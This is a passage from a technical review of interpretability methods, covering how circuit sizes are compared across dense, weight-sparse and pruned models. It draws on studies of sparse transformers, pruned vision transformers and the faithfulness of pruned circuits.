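
Single ablations picked the better 50 features, but adding the next 750 barely helped. Chen, He and Mesgarani attribute this to redundancy and compensation between features. Random order can't be the only problem, because the curve is already almost flat between 50 and 200 features, where most of the scores are not zero. Even when ablating a feature had a measurable effect, that effect apparently didn't predict well which features work well together.

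The choice of ranking would have a large effect on k90. Ranked by gradients, 800 features recovered an average of 90% of Gemma's logit difference and 76% of Llama's, so k90 is about 800 for Gemma and higher for Llama. Ranking by single ablations would give a much higher k90 for both models on the same task.

Chen, He and Mesgarani also tested a correction for interactions. For two features b and c, with M for the performance that a set of features recovers, they define

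synergy(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

Positive synergy means that a pair of features does more together than separately, and negative synergy means that the two overlap. In Llama, a feature for words beginning with "J" had positive synergy with a feature for given names and negative synergy with a feature for "Jacob". The correction raises the rank of features near the cut-off that have positive synergy with features already in the circuit. With it, 50 features matched the full model about as well as 75 from the plain gradient ranking. By 200 features, the advantage had nearly vanished. Interactions therefore matter most for the smallest circuits, which are the ones used in a size comparison.

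### Large weights that do nothing

Measuring effects still has a clear advantage over reading a model's weights directly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested whether large weights are the important ones in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic's interpretability team. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then rewrote it in terms of tokens, positions, learned features and output scores. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one of these units on another, which they calculated by multiplying the matrices in between. The rewritten model has about 331 million virtual weights.

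All of these connections share a residual stream of only 256 channels, so they can't all be set independently, and some become large as a side effect of others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions, and they score every weight on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how far removing the weight moves the output probabilities, measured in KL divergence. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing the weight, which is negative for a harmful weight.

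A weight's magnitude was a poor guide to how much effect it had or whether that effect helped. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model counteracted this weight so reliably that it was about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, and what little effect it had made the predictions worse. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights favoured sensible continuations and improved the predictions.

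Most virtual weights hardly mattered. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70%, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. All the weights lower the loss by about 4.94 nats compared with uniform guessing, so these increases are 0.2% and 1.4% of that reduction. Removing the same share of weights by smallest magnitude did far more damage at every level tested. Keeping only the most effective 1% made the model much worse.

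Turner and colleagues estimated the summed curve from a random sample of 7,765 weights, because measuring helpfulness for every weight would take too much compute. About 2.4% of the weights held 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% held 99%. The researchers expect that removing many weights together would have effects that these sums miss, and they did not test the sets of weights that helpfulness would select.

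Although 2.4% is a small fraction, it amounts to about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. A circuit for one behaviour would need fewer, since these weights serve everything the model does. But a percentage alone can mislead, as it did for the two Pythia models, because rewriting a model in finer units can lower the percentage while leaving more to explain.

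## Compare models of equal capability: the weight-sparse transformer study

A fixed target loss makes two circuits equally good at one task, but their models may still differ in other abilities. A model that has learned little can have small circuits for that reason alone. For example, a network trained only to close quotation marks would not need to use the same channels for other concepts, so its circuit might be tiny, but the network could not write code. Researchers therefore compare models of equal capability when they want to attribute smaller circuits to a training method.

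Suppose method A produces a small model with a pretraining loss of 1.20 nats and circuits of 600 edges, and a larger model with a loss of 1.00 and circuits of 1,800 edges. Method B produces a model with a loss of 1.00 and circuits of 900 edges. At equal loss, B's circuits are half the size of A's, but a researcher who compared B's model with A's small one would find A's circuits a third smaller.

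The usual measure of capability is pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy per token on text like the training data. Gao and colleagues plot models with losses between roughly 0.9 and 1.3 nats. A model with a loss of 0.9 gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 0.41, which falls to 0.27 at a loss of 1.3.

### Two plots

Size-loss curves compare two models with the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues mark the circuit-size axis from 256 to 65,536 edges and the task-loss axis from 0.002 to 0.5 nats. Both axes are logarithmic, so a constant horizontal gap between the curves means a constant ratio of circuit sizes.

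The size-capability curve compares many models at one target loss, 0.15 nats in this study. Each model is a point, with pretraining loss on the horizontal axis and circuit size on the vertical axis. Lower is better on both, so the best models are towards the bottom left. The vertical distance between two models with the same pretraining loss gives the ratio of their circuit sizes. The horizontal distance between two models with circuits of the same size shows how much less capable one of them is.

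The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both loss and circuit size. A change in training can move a model along this frontier, giving it smaller circuits but a higher loss. It can also move the frontier itself, so that models can have smaller circuits at the same loss. Only the second kind of change makes models more interpretable at a given capability, assuming that circuit size measures interpretability.

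Two models rarely have exactly the same loss, but a researcher can interpolate between models with similar losses. If sparse models with losses of 1.00 and 1.10 have circuits of 1,600 and 800 edges, a reasonable estimate for a loss of 1.05 is √(1,600 × 800), or about 1,130 edges.

### How the sparse models were trained

Gao and colleagues used a design close to GPT-2. Most of their models have 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. They trained the models on Python code generated by two OpenAI models, so "capability" in this study means skill at predicting synthetic Python. The data included 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python, although some smaller experiments used only the simple part.

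The number of nonzero weights in a model is its L0. To keep L0 small, the training program does the following:

1. At each step, the optimiser computes an update for every weight, including the weights that are currently zero.
2. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The rule also covers the biases and the token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.
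3. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough to be among the entries kept. The optimiser still tracks the gradients of all weights, so it can build up pressure on a weight that is currently zero.
4. Training starts with a fully dense model, and L0 falls linearly to its final value over the first half of training. For the largest and sparsest models, a decline over the first 80% worked better.
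5. The learning rate includes a factor of 1/√L0, because sparser models need larger updates. A hundredfold cut in L0 raises this factor tenfold. Without it, the gradual decline in L0 brought no benefit.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. OpenAI describes the goal as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections. The program also leaves each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights so that fewer of them stop working. Gao and colleagues found that this rule made the loss worse, and they are not sure they would use it again.

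The design limits activations as well as weights, which also affects the comparison. By default, it keeps only the largest quarter of the activation values at each location and sets the rest to zero.

The other is a dense table that adjusts the score of each next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Some of the models have an L0 of only 0.9 million, so L0 evidently excludes it. Gao and colleagues accept this dense component because its meaning is simple and the MLPs and attention heads then don't have to memorise which tokens often follow each other. The table lowers the pretraining loss without adding to the measured circuit size, so a fair comparison needs the same table in the dense model.

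### The sixteenfold difference

On the size-loss plot, the sparse and dense models' circuits differ in size by a factor of roughly 16, averaged over the 20 tasks. Gao and colleagues could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges.

The sixteenfold gap is large compared with the differences among the sparse models themselves. The circuit-size axis of the size-capability plot is marked from 512 to 4,096 edges, an eightfold range that covers models with very different losses and numbers of weights. A small mismatch in pretraining loss is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Circuit size would cross that whole range between losses of 1.3 and 0.9 if it doubled for every 0.13 nats of improvement. At that rate, a mismatch of 0.05 nats would change the ratio of circuit sizes by a factor of about 1.3.

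The published ratio applies to one level of capability. It could grow with capability if dense models become more entangled as they learn more, or shrink if sparse models have to pack more concepts into each neuron. A plot with separate frontiers for dense and sparse models would show whether the ratio grows or shrinks. An independent replication on natural-language tasks, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the size-loss result.

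The released files would allow part of this analysis. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* lists the sparse models behind the size-capability plot and three dense models, the larger two being two and four times as wide as the smallest. It also lists four versions of the pruning procedure. One version of the published algorithm used 768 tuning runs, while another used 256 and added logit rescaling. A comparison of two models should therefore use circuits from the same version. The document is labeled as AI-generated and lightly edited, so anyone reusing the files should check these settings first.

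### Fewer weights, wider models and sparser activations

The sparse models in the size-capability plot have an L0 of 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 or 14.8 million. Their total parameter count, including zeros, varies separately. In a related chart, it ranges from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion in fourfold steps, each corresponding to a doubling of the model's width.

Lowering L0 while keeping the total number of weights fixed moves a model along the frontier, toward worse pretraining loss and smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues' explanation for the smaller circuits is that a neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them. The loss gets worse because the model has fewer nonzero weights in which to store what it learns.

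Widening the model while keeping L0 and the number of layers fixed moves the frontier itself. Both the pretraining loss and the circuit size improve. Gao and colleagues give two reasons:

- **More possible arrangements.** The wider model can represent more functions with the same number of nonzero weights, because it can choose where to put them from a larger set of positions.
- **Fewer connections per neuron.** Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so the same L0 leaves each neuron with half as many nonzero weights on average.

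A short calculation shows how much freedom the first reason involves. For a model with N parameters in total, the number of bits needed to specify which L0 of them are nonzero is

log₂ (N choose L0)

At an L0 of 3.7 million, a model with 29.7 million parameters has 1 nonzero weight in 8, and specifying the positions takes about 4.3 bits per nonzero weight. A model with 475.1 million parameters has 1 in 128, which takes about 8.4 bits per nonzero weight. The wider model can therefore store nearly twice as much information in the pattern of its connections, which is consistent with its better pretraining loss. It also has fewer connections per neuron, which is consistent with its smaller circuits. Because widening changes both properties, the plot can't show how much each contributes.

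Activation sparsity works best at an intermediate level. Gao and colleagues varied the fraction of activations the model keeps while holding L0 and total parameters fixed. Some sparsity improved the frontier between capability and circuit size, but past a certain point other models were better on both. The best level also depends on how sparse the weights are, since sparse weights let a model keep more activations without its neurons representing several unrelated concepts.

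Weight sparsity also makes activations sparser as a side effect. Residual-stream values are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to their average and a few are extreme. Kurtosis rose when L0 fell and when total parameters increased. They treat this as a sign of better features, because a channel that is barely active on most inputs and strongly active on a few is more likely to represent one specific thing.

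Circuit size and a second measure give conflicting results about the effect of lowering L0. Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation in a circuit with a switch between two values and measured how much the task loss rose. If the loss barely changes, an explanation of the circuit only has to cover when each node is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but at the same L0, wider models generally had a smaller rise in loss and also had smaller circuits. Lowering L0 at a fixed total size shrank the circuits but generally made the rise in loss larger. A model with a very low L0 may therefore use fewer nodes but encode more information in the exact strength of each one.

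### More training gives larger circuits

Training on more tokens improved the pretraining loss but generally enlarged the pruned circuits. Gao and colleagues found that a larger token budget did not improve the frontier overall, at least around the amounts they used.

This result supports comparing models of equal capability, because it shows that stopping training early is enough to give a model smaller circuits. It also means that a narrow model trained for a long time and a wide model trained briefly could reach the same pretraining loss with circuits of different sizes. Researchers who compare two training methods should therefore report the number of training tokens as well as the loss, and ideally keep that number equal too.

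The cause is less clear. A model trained for longer may learn rarer patterns and store them in neurons it already uses for common ones, which would make each simple behaviour harder to isolate. It may also add small refinements to a behaviour it has already learned, and a search with a strict target loss might keep some of them. Measuring circuits throughout one training run, at several target losses, would help distinguish these explanations. Refinements should matter most at strict targets, while shared neurons could enlarge the circuits at loose targets too.

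### What equal pretraining loss leaves unequal

Two models with the same pretraining loss can still differ in skill at a particular task. Suppose the tokens that close a quotation make up 1 in 1,000 training tokens, and one model's loss on them is 0.3 nats higher than another's. That difference is twice the target loss for a circuit, but it raises the model's average loss by only 0.0003 nats, far too little to notice when choosing a matched pair.

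Gao and colleagues set to zero the query channel that the quotation circuit uses to find the opening quote, and the model's average pretraining loss rose by only 0.00015 nats per token. In practice, two models could therefore count as equally capable even if one of them lacked a working mechanism for a task in the study.

Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models do poorly on the same tokens. The per-token losses of a sparse and a dense model had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random seeds. This makes it less likely that the sparse model reached the same average loss by being good at very different things. But such a correlation comes mostly from differences between easy and hard tokens, so a modest difference in skill on a few kinds of token would hardly change it. A more direct check is to report both models' unpruned loss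 on every task, then recompute the ratio using only the tasks where those losses are close.

The models in a pair matched on pretraining loss also differ in width, total parameters and training compute. Researchers could match them on one of these instead, but that would answer a different question.

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How much smaller are the circuits of an equally capable sparse model? |
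| Total parameters | What happens when training sets most weights in a model of this size to zero? |
| Nonzero weights | Does spreading the same number of weights over a wider model make circuits smaller? |
| Training compute | How much capability does a developer on a fixed budget give up for smaller circuits? |

Matching models on pretraining loss is the right choice for a claim about interpretability at a given capability. It leaves out the compute needed to reach that loss, which is very high for weight-sparse models. The last row of the table would show this.

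Gao and colleagues also write that numbers from different plots are difficult to compare, because they ran many experiments at different times with slightly different settings. For example, according to OpenAI, the model with the quotation circuit has 118 million parameters and came from an older training method that handled several values of L0 at once. The circuit includes an attention head in layer 10, so this model also has more than the usual 8 layers. Gao and colleagues also found a bug that made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse in a few steps in the middle of training. They left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse on both measures. Uneven settings matter less within one plot, but a reader can't safely divide a dense model's circuit size in one plot by a sparse model's in another.

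### The cost of sparse training and the limit on scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Most of their weights are zero, but skipping the multiplications by zero is usually slower than running the model as if it were dense. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights lie in irregular positions. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Running the model as if it were dense uses the faster units, but nearly all of the multiplications are by zero.

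Training adds further inefficiencies. The method computes gradients for all the weights to decide which should return from zero. Training also starts from a dense model, so much of it takes place before the model is fully sparse. Many neurons stop working during training, which wastes part of the model. Gao and colleagues expect better software and optimisation to reduce these inefficiencies. However, they argue that irregular sparsity can never match the efficiency of dense models, even on specialised chips, because the wiring needed to connect arbitrary positions takes up space that could hold more arithmetic units.

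They conclude that using this method to train frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, will be infeasible. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that sparse training needs substantially more computation, and they work from dense pretrained models instead.

Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and an existing dense model's before every attention and MLP block. They then changed one channel in the sparse model, such as the one that classifies the opening quote, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models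 represent some of the same information, but they don't show that the dense model has a circuit as small as the sparse one's.

Keeping larger models interpretable is an obstacle in addition to compute. Gao and colleagues report that they have not yet managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while preserving interpretability. The largest L0 in their size-capability plot is 14.8 million, so the improvement from widening the model is a trend among small models, and extending it to much larger ones would be speculative. The abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still describes scaling as a remaining challenge. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of interpretable sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The series would show whether the same kinds of circuit recur as models become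 more capable.

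## Repeat the comparison on other models, and separate edges from nodes

Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold difference is in the number of edges, which in their study are nonzero weights between kept nodes. A weight-sparse model has few nonzero weights, so its circuits would have fewer edges than a dense model's even with the same number of nodes. Studies of other sparse models help show how much of a reduction in edges comes from this sparsity.

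### How weight density affects the edge count

Suppose a circuit keeps m nodes that could feed n others through one weight matrix. In a dense model nearly every weight is nonzero, so the circuit has about m × n edges there. If only a fraction p of the weights is nonzero, and those weights fall at random, the expected number of edges is

p × m × n

With m = n = 50 and p = 0.01, the dense circuit has 2,500 edges and the sparse one has 25. The edge count falls by a factor of 1/p, or 100, while the number of nodes stays the same.

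The nodes that a real search keeps tend to be better connected to each other than this. If the weights were placed at random, each of the 50 receiving nodes would have a probability of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, of connecting to none of the 50 sending nodes. About 30 receiving nodes would therefore get only the fixed averages that stand in for deleted parts. Their output would be constant, so a search could delete them with little effect. If every receiving node needs at least one edge, the sparse circuit has at least 50 edges, and the dense circuit is at most 50 times larger.

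A factor c can express how much better connected the kept nodes are than random ones. With the subscripts d for dense and s for sparse,

edge ratio = (m_d × n_d) / (c × p × m_s × n_s)

If p is 0.01 and both circuits have 50 nodes on each side, an edge ratio of 16 means c is about 6. If c were only 2, the sparse circuit could have 88 nodes on each side and still have one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense one. So the sparse circuit can have more nodes than the dense one even when the edge ratio is large.

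The reduction in edges may be partly built into the measure. Setting 99% of the weights to zero greatly reduces the number of edges between any two groups of nodes, no matter how the model organises its computation, so the edge count could fall even if each neuron still mixed as many concepts as before.

A defender can reply that the missing connections have weights of zero, so they need no explanation. A complete account of the dense circuit, however, has to deal with 2,500 weights, if only to show that most of them don't matter.

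Both points are right, but they concern different claims. The edge count measures how many connections a reader has to explain. The argument from superposition implies that training gathers a behaviour into fewer parts. The edge count is weak evidence for that claim, and the node count is a better test of it.

### Controls for density

The simplest control is to report the number of nodes as well as edges, because the two can shrink by very different amounts. On four tasks, Draye and colleagues' sparse-attention circuits had up to 97 times fewer edges but at most 4.5 times fewer heads.

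Researchers should also report both counts and percentages, and state the total that each percentage is based on. Suppose a sparse model has 3 million weights, of which 30,000 are nonzero, and a circuit contains 3,000 of the nonzero weights. The circuit then contains 10% of the model's nonzero weights but 0.1% of all its weights.

A density-matched baseline estimates the reduction to expect from sparsity alone. A quick version multiplies the dense circuit's edge count by p. If the sparse circuit has at least that many edges, density can account for the whole reduction. This doesn't prove that the circuits are equally entangled, because a sparse circuit with fewer nodes can have the same edge count if they are well connected.

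A more demanding version uses a second sparse model, made by pruning a trained dense model to the same density with an ordinary compression method and training it briefly to recover its performance. Researchers can then search this model for circuits in the same way. If it shows the same reduction in edges, the reduction doesn't require training the model to be sparse from the start.

### Pruned vision transformers

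Zhang carried out much of this comparison on DeiT-III B/16, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. It divides each image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. Zhang pruned it with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by

|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ measures how large that input is over a set of images. For each output, Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more passes through the training data. Accuracy was 83.7% for the original model, 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed and 61.5% with 90% removed.

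The first version of the study, from March 2026, compared circuits at up to 70% sparsity. For each of 100 classes, Zhang used Gao and colleagues' masking method to find the nodes necessary for distinguishing that class from the others. The last column of the table shows the circuit's share of all weights divided by the fraction of weights that survived pruning. This calculation assumes Zhang's percentages refer to all the weights of the original model, which is consistent with how the percentages fall as sparsity rises.

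| Weights removed | Nodes in circuit | Circuit's share of all weights | Circuit's share of surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.0% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| 10% | 36.4% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 30% | 36.4% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 39.8% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 12.9% | 43.1% |

At 70% sparsity, the circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges than the dense model's, containing 12.9% of all weights compared with 32.4%. Density alone would predict 0.3 × 32.4%, or 9.7%. The pruned circuits were about a third larger than that because they included more nodes. Zhang suggests that pruning reduces what each neuron can do, so the model spreads its computation over more of them. Zhang also warns that the lower edge counts partly reflect the sparsity of the whole network.

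The counting rule makes this reduction almost automatic. According to a later revision of the study, most weights count as part of a circuit if the node they feed is in it, even if the node they come from isn't. Because Wanda removes the same fraction of the weights into every output, the number of edges per kept node must fall in proportion to density. Gao and colleagues count only weights with a kept node at both ends, so the two studies' edge counts aren't directly comparable.

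Zhang also proposed a summary score for circuits, Normalized Circuit Quality (NCQ):

NCQ = (circuit's accuracy / full model's accuracy) × (1 − nodes in circuit / all nodes)

A high NCQ is meant to show that a circuit is both faithful and compact. The published NCQ rose from 0.602 for the dense model to 0.780 at 70% sparsity, but these values match a calculation that uses the share of edges, while the formula uses the share of nodes. For the dense model, 0.891 × (1 − 0.324) gives 0.602, where 0.891 is the circuit's accuracy and 0.324 is its share of edges. With the share of nodes, the same calculation gives 0.63 for the dense model and 0.52 for the pruned one, and dividing by the full models' accuracies is unlikely to change this order. The pruned model's better score therefore comes entirely from its smaller share of edges. The revision no longer uses NCQ.

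### What happened to neurons, features and explanations

Zhang tested whether the pruned models were easier to interpret in other ways. For each class, Zhang took the 50 most important neurons in an early, a middle and a late layer. Zhang then measured how well a neuron's activity separated the class from the others, how consistently it responded to images of the class, how widely its activity spread over all classes, and how much ablating the 50 together changed the output. None of these four measures improved consistently with sparsity.

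The results for learned features were similar. Zhang trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of each model. The learned features were slightly more selective at 10% sparsity, but this gain disappeared at higher sparsity. The autoencoders also reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately, with a normalised error of 0.059 at 70% sparsity compared with 0.0075 for the dense model. Feature comparisons therefore partly reflect how well each autoencoder fits.

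The first version reported that light pruning modestly improved attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Zhang revealed each image's pixels in order of marked relevance and measured how quickly the model became confident. The score peaked at 0.714 at 30% sparsity and fell to 0.663 at 70%.

In the revision, Zhang added a control by giving the dense model the same extra training without pruning it. Its score rose from 0.599 to 0.708, higher than the 70% sparse model's 0.662. The apparent benefit of pruning therefore came from the extra training, which had made the models more confident. After Zhang divided the scores by each model's confidence, the original, retrained and pruned models scored 0.770, 0.790 and 0.766.

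### The comparison after stricter matching

The revision also matched the circuits more carefully. The first version used similar but unequal accuracies. In the revision, each circuit had to reproduce its own full model's decisions equally well, as measured by Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters because a heavily pruned model may rarely predict a given class, and a circuit can then agree with it by almost always outputting "no". One 90% sparse model's circuits contained 14.2% of the nodes when compared on raw agreement, but 15.9% at equal κ.

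With this matching, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained 15.6% to 15.9%. The large difference in the first version shrank to less than one percentage point, but the pruned models' circuits were still larger. They had about a third as many weights as the dense model's circuits at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but they contained a slightly larger share of the weights left after pruning. Extra training without pruning enlarged the circuits by only 0.24 percentage points, so it explains little of the increase at 70% sparsity. In a second vision model, DeiT-B, pruned circuits were also larger on average, although two of the four differences were too uncertain to show which circuits were larger.

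Zhang found several choices in the search that could change the result:

- If the search saw all the images of a class first and the others afterwards, in the same order each time, one 90% sparse model's circuits were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's. With a shuffled order the difference was 1.5 points. A new random seed for the masks barely changed it.
- Ablation reduces the variation in the residual stream, and the normalisation step then scales it back up, so a few nodes can stand in for many. Zhang prevented this amplification. Without that restriction, two pruned models' circuits were 0.2 and 2.3 points smaller than the dense model's instead of 0.8 and 0.3 points larger, though neither reduction was statistically clear.
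- If Zhang trained circuits on the true labels, they could learn rules that the model doesn't use. Asked to recognise images of an unrelated class as the target class, dense circuits with 19% of the nodes were right 92.9% of the time on new images.

The claim that pruning slightly enlarges circuits therefore depends on how the search treats normalisation. There is better support for the claim that pruning doesn't clearly reduce the number of nodes in a circuit, because none of Zhang's checks found a statistically clear reduction.

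### Pruning a trained model and training it sparse

Zhang's results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because pruning a trained network is a much weaker intervention than training it under a limit on connections. Wanda starts with neurons that have already learned to represent several concepts and removes weights in a way that disturbs their outputs as little as possible. The removed weights then stay at zero during a short period of further training. Gao and colleagues' limit applies while the network is still learning, so neurons can take on different roles.

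The models also differ in density and width. An MLP neuron in Zhang's 70% sparse model still reads from about 230 of the 768 channels, and one in the 90% sparse model reads from about 77. OpenAI aimed for a few dozen connections per neuron. Zhang's models were no wider than the original, while Gao and colleagues widened theirs.

Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang divided each MLP block into 12 groups of units with as little weight as possible between them, then compared the result with shuffled weights. The advantage over shuffled weights was 0.27 in the dense model, about 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. The circuits did not become more modular, however, because those for related classes, such as two kinds of bird, did not become more distinct from those for unrelated classes.

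The missing experiment would compare a vision model trained sparse from the start with ordinary models pruned to the same densities. A matching pair of language models would show whether Zhang's result comes from pruning or from the switch to images.

### Which conclusions survive a change of extraction

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained 8-layer transformers with 415.7 million parameters. Some were dense, and others were sparse from the start of training, with 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights at zero. They used three random seeds at each level. The models learned to predict the next command in short proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Of the nine tasks, four needed one rule of logic and five needed a combination of rules.

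Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph from these models. The core circuit contains only attention outputs and MLP neurons. A wider graph adds the parts that read, write and route information. The third is the smallest circuit they tested whose task loss stayed within a set limit.

The main size comparison is between models that started a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, from different checkpoints. One checkpoint had learned from a curriculum that moved from single-rule tasks to the full set, and the others had learned only single-rule or only combined-rule tasks. The comparison therefore tests whether a ranking by size stays the same when the extraction changes. It doesn't show whether sparse circuits are smaller, because it averages over the five sparsity levels.

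At the default loss limit, repeating the search for the core circuit, or treating queries and keys as separate nodes in the other graphs, changed a circuit's share of the possible nodes by at most 2.4 percentage points. All three pairs of conditions kept their order. But the order changed when Sheng and Fu raised the limit from 0.04 to 0.08, so a ranking at only one loss limit would have been misleading.

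The models trained with the curriculum had the smallest core circuits and were also the most accurate. The other models averaged no more than about 33% accuracy after reinforcement learning, so this does not compare circuit sizes at equal capability. In the curriculum models' circuits for combined-rule tasks, 34% of nodes with one set of training data and 16% with another did not appear in the circuits for the corresponding single-rule tasks, compared with at most about 5% in the other conditions. In a 75% sparse model, ablating these nodes reduced accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. Two circuits can therefore be similar in size but differ in whether they contain the parts that combine simpler skills.

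Claims that two models share a circuit were much less stable than rankings by size. Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in a dense model and in a 75% sparse one. On prompts that both models solved, the lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by listing order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.16, almost the same as for a random baseline that accounted for the connections' scores.

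Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the kind of graph, the search and its threshold, the rule for ties, the random baseline and the treatment of queries and keys. A comparison of sizes should also report the node and edge counts of both the dense and sparse models.

### Sparse connections without a new model

Yan and colleagues apply sparsity to a trained dense model without deleting its weights. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, approximates a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. It seeks to minimise

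average ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

where h is an activation vector from a sample of text. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can rank and ablate these units like neurons.

Yan and colleagues compared their units with those from methods that train a separate network or decomposition. They compared circuits only when the models with the replacements had cross-entropies within 0.001 of each other before pruning. They report that their method needed fewer active edges and fewer units for the same performance across tasks on GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. Most of these tests replaced a single MLP matrix, so they measure circuits within one part of a model.

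As a control for density, the study also tests an exact factorisation of W, in which each unit connects to nearly every input and output. For an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, each unit has about 3,840 edges. Yan and colleagues conclude that factorisation alone does not account for their method's advantage. Part of the saving in edges still comes from designing each sparse unit to have fewer edges. The reduction in the number of units is therefore more informative, although the methods start with different sets of units to choose from.

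### Sparse activations create a similar problem

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the 8 with the largest activations stay active at each token. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gave the correct next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

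This count also has a built-in limit, but on nodes. With 8 active neurons in each of five layers, at most 40 MLP neurons can be active at one token. Korznikov and colleagues replaced deleted neurons with zero, so deleting an inactive neuron does not change the model's output. They also searched each prompt separately, which tends to give smaller circuits.

The comparison with dense models gives more direct evidence about the neurons. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which passages would activate that neuron. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for a dense model with the same loss, and 67% for a dense model of the same width, where chance was 50%. Extra neurons alone don't explain the gain, since the sparse model also beat the dense model of the same width. To control for density when comparing circuit sizes, one could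 run the same search on the dense models and divide each circuit's size by the number of neurons active on its prompt.

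## Check that the small circuit is what the model really uses

A circuit's low node or edge count is evidence about a model only if the intact model uses that circuit. The usual search doesn't test this, because it looks for any set of deletions that leaves a low task loss, and the pruned network may reach that loss in a way the intact network never does.

### How deletions can create a mechanism

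Choosing which parts to delete is a form of training. The weights stay fixed, but each setting of the mask gives a different network, and the search selects one that does well on the task. There are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so specifying one choice takes about 291 bits, while specifying a rule that sorts ten names into two groups takes only 10. With so many more choices than rules, some choice of 30 nodes could easily follow a given rule by accident, although the counts don't prove that one will.

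Deleting nodes can create a behaviour that the intact model lacks, if those nodes normally cancel the effect of others. Suppose that after a male name, node P adds 3 to the score of the word "is" and node Q subtracts 3. The intact model then gives "is" no boost. If the search keeps P and deletes Q, the pruned model boosts "is" after male names.

Cancellation can also hide parts that the model uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where removing either of two parts alone changes the output but removing both doesn't, for example because they push the output in opposite directions. An ordinary search would delete both and report a smaller circuit, while Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

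### Masks on random weights

A mask alone can make a network perform well, even if the network's weights are random and never trained. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, subnetworks of random networks did as well as a dense network with trained weights once the random networks were wide and deep enough.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found a similar result in machine translation. They built a transformer from a single layer of random weights, reused at each depth with a different mask. With word embeddings from a trained model, the subnetworks reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation test and 92% of a larger one's on another.

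The search created the translation mechanism by using the translation data to choose which random weights to keep. Low task loss after pruning therefore does not prove that the original network performed the task in that way, or at all.

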